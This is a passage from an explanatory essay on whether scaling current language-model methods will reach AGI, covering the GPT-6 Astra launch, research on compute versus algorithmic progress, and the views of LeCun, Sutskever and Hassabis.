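Brockman went further on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. However, Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, and the company's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not claim that it is.

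OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). A system could meet that definition without inventing a theory or a genre of art. Brockman didn't apply this definition strictly to Astra. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took these remarks as a sign that the term had become marketing, a complaint Hassabis had made in January.

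OpenAI's own results leave room for doubt even under the charter's definition. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the professional-work tests in the announcement, and 40.9% on the company's internal data science tasks. These scores are hard to reconcile with Astra outperforming people at most office work, though they don't mean that it fails at most of that work, because test designers choose difficult tasks.

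Astra shows that scaling still improves models. OpenAI said it trained Astra in its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs. But it also credited years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and didn't say how much each contributed.

### How much past progress came from compute

"Algorithmic progress in language models" (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated how much of the improvement in earlier models came from more compute and how much from better algorithms. The researchers collected results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They fitted a formula similar to Chinchilla's, but with each year of better algorithms having the same effect as adding parameters and data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.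 Even so, they attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to more compute, and the rest to algorithms.

In "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" (November 2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which algorithms had produced these savings. Earlier estimates implied that getting the same result took about 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012. When they tested the main innovations on small models, they could explain less than a tenfold saving. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten, so the total was under 100.

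They explained most of the remaining efficiency gain by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Including this effect, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the switch to transformers.

A simplified example shows how an advantage can grow like this. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is compute measured from the point at which the two perform equally well. To match the new design, the old one needs this many times more compute:

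M = C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 20% larger than a, the old design needs 2.5 times as much compute at C = 100, but 40 times as much at C = 100 million. A researcher who compared the two only on small models would see little reason to switch.

The two studies differ because Ho and colleagues' main estimate assumes that algorithmic progress brings a steady saving in compute for models of every size. If the saving depends on size, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between algorithms and scaling. Developers got most of the transformer's benefit only because they scaled it, but scaling LSTMs would have helped them much less.

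This supports Hassabis's general picture, in which rare large advances and scaling multiply each other's effects. It supports his forecast less, because AGI may not need another design like the one that mattered so much before 2023. Both studies also measured how well models predict text, so their results largely leave out the gains from reasoning training.

A newer study, "Is there 'Secret Sauce' in Large Language Model Development?" (2026), supports the case for scale. Matthias Mertens and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of 809 models from 2022 to 2025, separating the effect of training compute from those of release date and developer. Among the leading models, compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. Algorithms mattered more for smaller models, and the same company could train two models whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than 40. But all the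 models came from one period and used broadly similar methods, so the study can show that compute separates today's leaders from the rest, but not how much a new idea would add.

### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025. In 2023 he called large language models "an off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. He thinks they are useful but learn from the wrong data, predict the wrong thing and can't really plan.

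LeCun argues that text alone can't teach a system how the world works. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the eyes send the brain roughly 2 megabytes a second, has received about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, as much as the text that trains the largest language models. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because most of what people see is repetitive, and blind children also grow up to be intelligent.

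He doesn't think predicting every pixel of a video is the answer either, because a model would waste its capacity on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. In 2022 he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what comes next. In simplified form, training minimises

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

E is an encoder that turns an observation into a list of numbers, x is the present observation, a is an action, and y is the observation that follows. P predicts the encoding of y. The encoder can leave out the leaves if they don't help with prediction. But the error would be zero if the encoder gave every observation the same encoding, so the designers have to add something to prevent that.

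To plan, the system generates several sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the encoding of its goal. LeCun's team at Meta tested this in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then less than 62 hours of robot data. It controlled robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it picked up objects and put them in a new place in 65% to 80% of attempts. Planning each action took 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a model that generated video.

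V-JEPA 2 used a world model to choose its actions, but SIMA 2 does not use Genie 3 this way. Still, moving a cup takes seconds and is far simpler than planning a degree. LeCun is continuing this work at AMI Labs, a Paris company he co-founded, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

The Decoder grouped Hassabis with LeCun as a critic of the idea that language models alone will be enough. The two agree on that and on the need for world models. But Hassabis wants to add the missing pieces to a large foundation model, and he told Kantrowitz that Google planned eventually to combine its image, video and language work in one model. He also thinks that video generators already show some intuitive grasp of physics, although they work by predicting pixels, an approach LeCun considers a mistake.

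Mathematical results from 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of LeCun's view. He had argued that small errors accumulate as a model writes one token after another, so a long answer is almost certain to go wrong. Models have since learned to notice errors and go back, and they have written very long proofs that a computer verified. These results are much weaker evidence about whether language models can understand the physical world, and LeCun's case is now strongest on that question.

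### Sutskever and the age of research

Ilya Sutskever helped lead OpenAI's early scaling work as its chief scientist and now runs Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded in 2024. In November 2025 he told Patel that AI had an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to "the age of research" with big computers. He said pre-training had been a low-risk investment for companies because they knew that more data and compute would produce a better model. But he said the data were running out, and he didn't believe that increasing scale another hundredfold would transform everything.

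Sutskever thinks the main problem is that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Poor generalisation would explain why a model can do brilliantly on a test and then, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

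Sutskever later clarified on X that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but that something important would still be missing. That is very close to Hassabis's position, though Hassabis usually lists several missing abilities, while Sutskever suspects one underlying weakness in how models learn. If Sutskever is right, fixing that weakness would help with several items on Hassabis's list. Unlike LeCun, Sutskever didn't single out text as the problem or propose a replacement for language models. He said he had ideas about generalisation that he couldn't discuss publicly, so outsiders can't evaluate them.

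| | Are known methods enough for AGI? | What they want to add |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas (2022) | Yes | Size, speed, memory and better data |
| Brockman (2026) | Yes | More compute |
| Amodei (2026) | Probably | AI that speeds up AI research |
| Altman (2026) | Very nearly | Better algorithms, data centres and energy |
| Hassabis (April 2026) | About 50-50 | Continual learning, better memory and planning |
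| Sutskever (2025) | No | A way of learning that generalises better |
| Sutton (2025) | No | Agents that learn constantly from experience |
| LeCun | No | World models that predict in summary form |

### Will more training supply what is missing?

Believers in scaling can point out that people have often declared an ability out of reach shortly before a larger model acquired it, and that Hassabis admits to doing this himself. A recent example is Astra, which scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of whether a system can find its way through unfamiliar interactive environments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI had changed two settings in the software that ran the test, which may account for some of the improvement. But Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said Astra was also much more efficient at learning to solve new environments.

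Genewein and colleagues are more sceptical, writing that there is "relatively broad consensus" that the existing approach, even with reasoning, tools and retrieval, is insufficient for human-level AGI. That overstates the agreement, given what Brockman and Amodei have said. They more usefully distinguish evolutions of the existing approach from paradigm shifts, such as a completely new architecture. They class continual learning and much longer memory as evolutions, and think AGI will need some of them. On those terms, what Hassabis calls breakthroughs might not require a new paradigm.

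Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's co-authors, suggests that more training might not produce invention because models recombine concepts that people have already formed and lack a way to form new ones from raw observation. According to a summary by AI寒武纪, *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, a model that had only pre-Newtonian science to learn from would struggle to derive general relativity even with a huge amount of data. This is a harder version of Hassabis's Einstein Test, and nobody has run either test.

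In November 2026, Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute published Genewein (2026), an essay in *What comes after AGI?*. It lists scaling and technological paradigm shifts as separate routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with better coordination between agents and recursive self-improvement. The list shows that a Google DeepMind researcher considers scaling a possible way forward even after AGI. It doesn't show that anyone at the lab thinks a paradigm shift has to come before AGI, because the routes all start from AGI.

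### Can notes replace learning?

If a model can write down what it learns and read it later, it may not matter that its parameters stay fixed. OpenAI introduced an experimental feature like this with Astra in Codex, its coding tool. Earlier models summarised their work when the context window filled up, and a summary might leave out why a fix had failed. Astra keeps notes from one window to the next and can search the earlier windows. It also uses long texts better than GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test that requires finding the right one of eight similar items in 512,000 to 1 million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%.

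Notes should work well for facts and decisions, which make up much of what an employee learns about a company. They will probably work less well for skills. Someone who has read a thousand pages of notes on playing the violin still can't play it, and a model with notes about an unfamiliar branch of mathematics has to work through them again each time. Amodei would reply that a good enough model already has most of the skills and needs only the facts. A fair test would be to give one copy of a model six months of notes from a job, train another copy on the same experience, and compare them on new work. If the copy with notes did as well, Hassabis would have to stop treating continual learning as a requirement for AGI.

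### How demanding the definition is

Some of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Brockman can say that AGI has arrived and Hassabis that it is years away while agreeing on what Astra can do. LeCun objects to the term itself, and said in December 2025 that general intelligence doesn't exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that no finite system can be best at everything, but that a brain can in principle learn almost anything given enough time, memory and data.

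A less demanding definition of AGI would not settle the whole dispute. According to AI寒武纪, Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, a far lower standard than Hassabis's. Yet in the November 2026 version of their report, two months after Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, they still thought the existing approach fell short.
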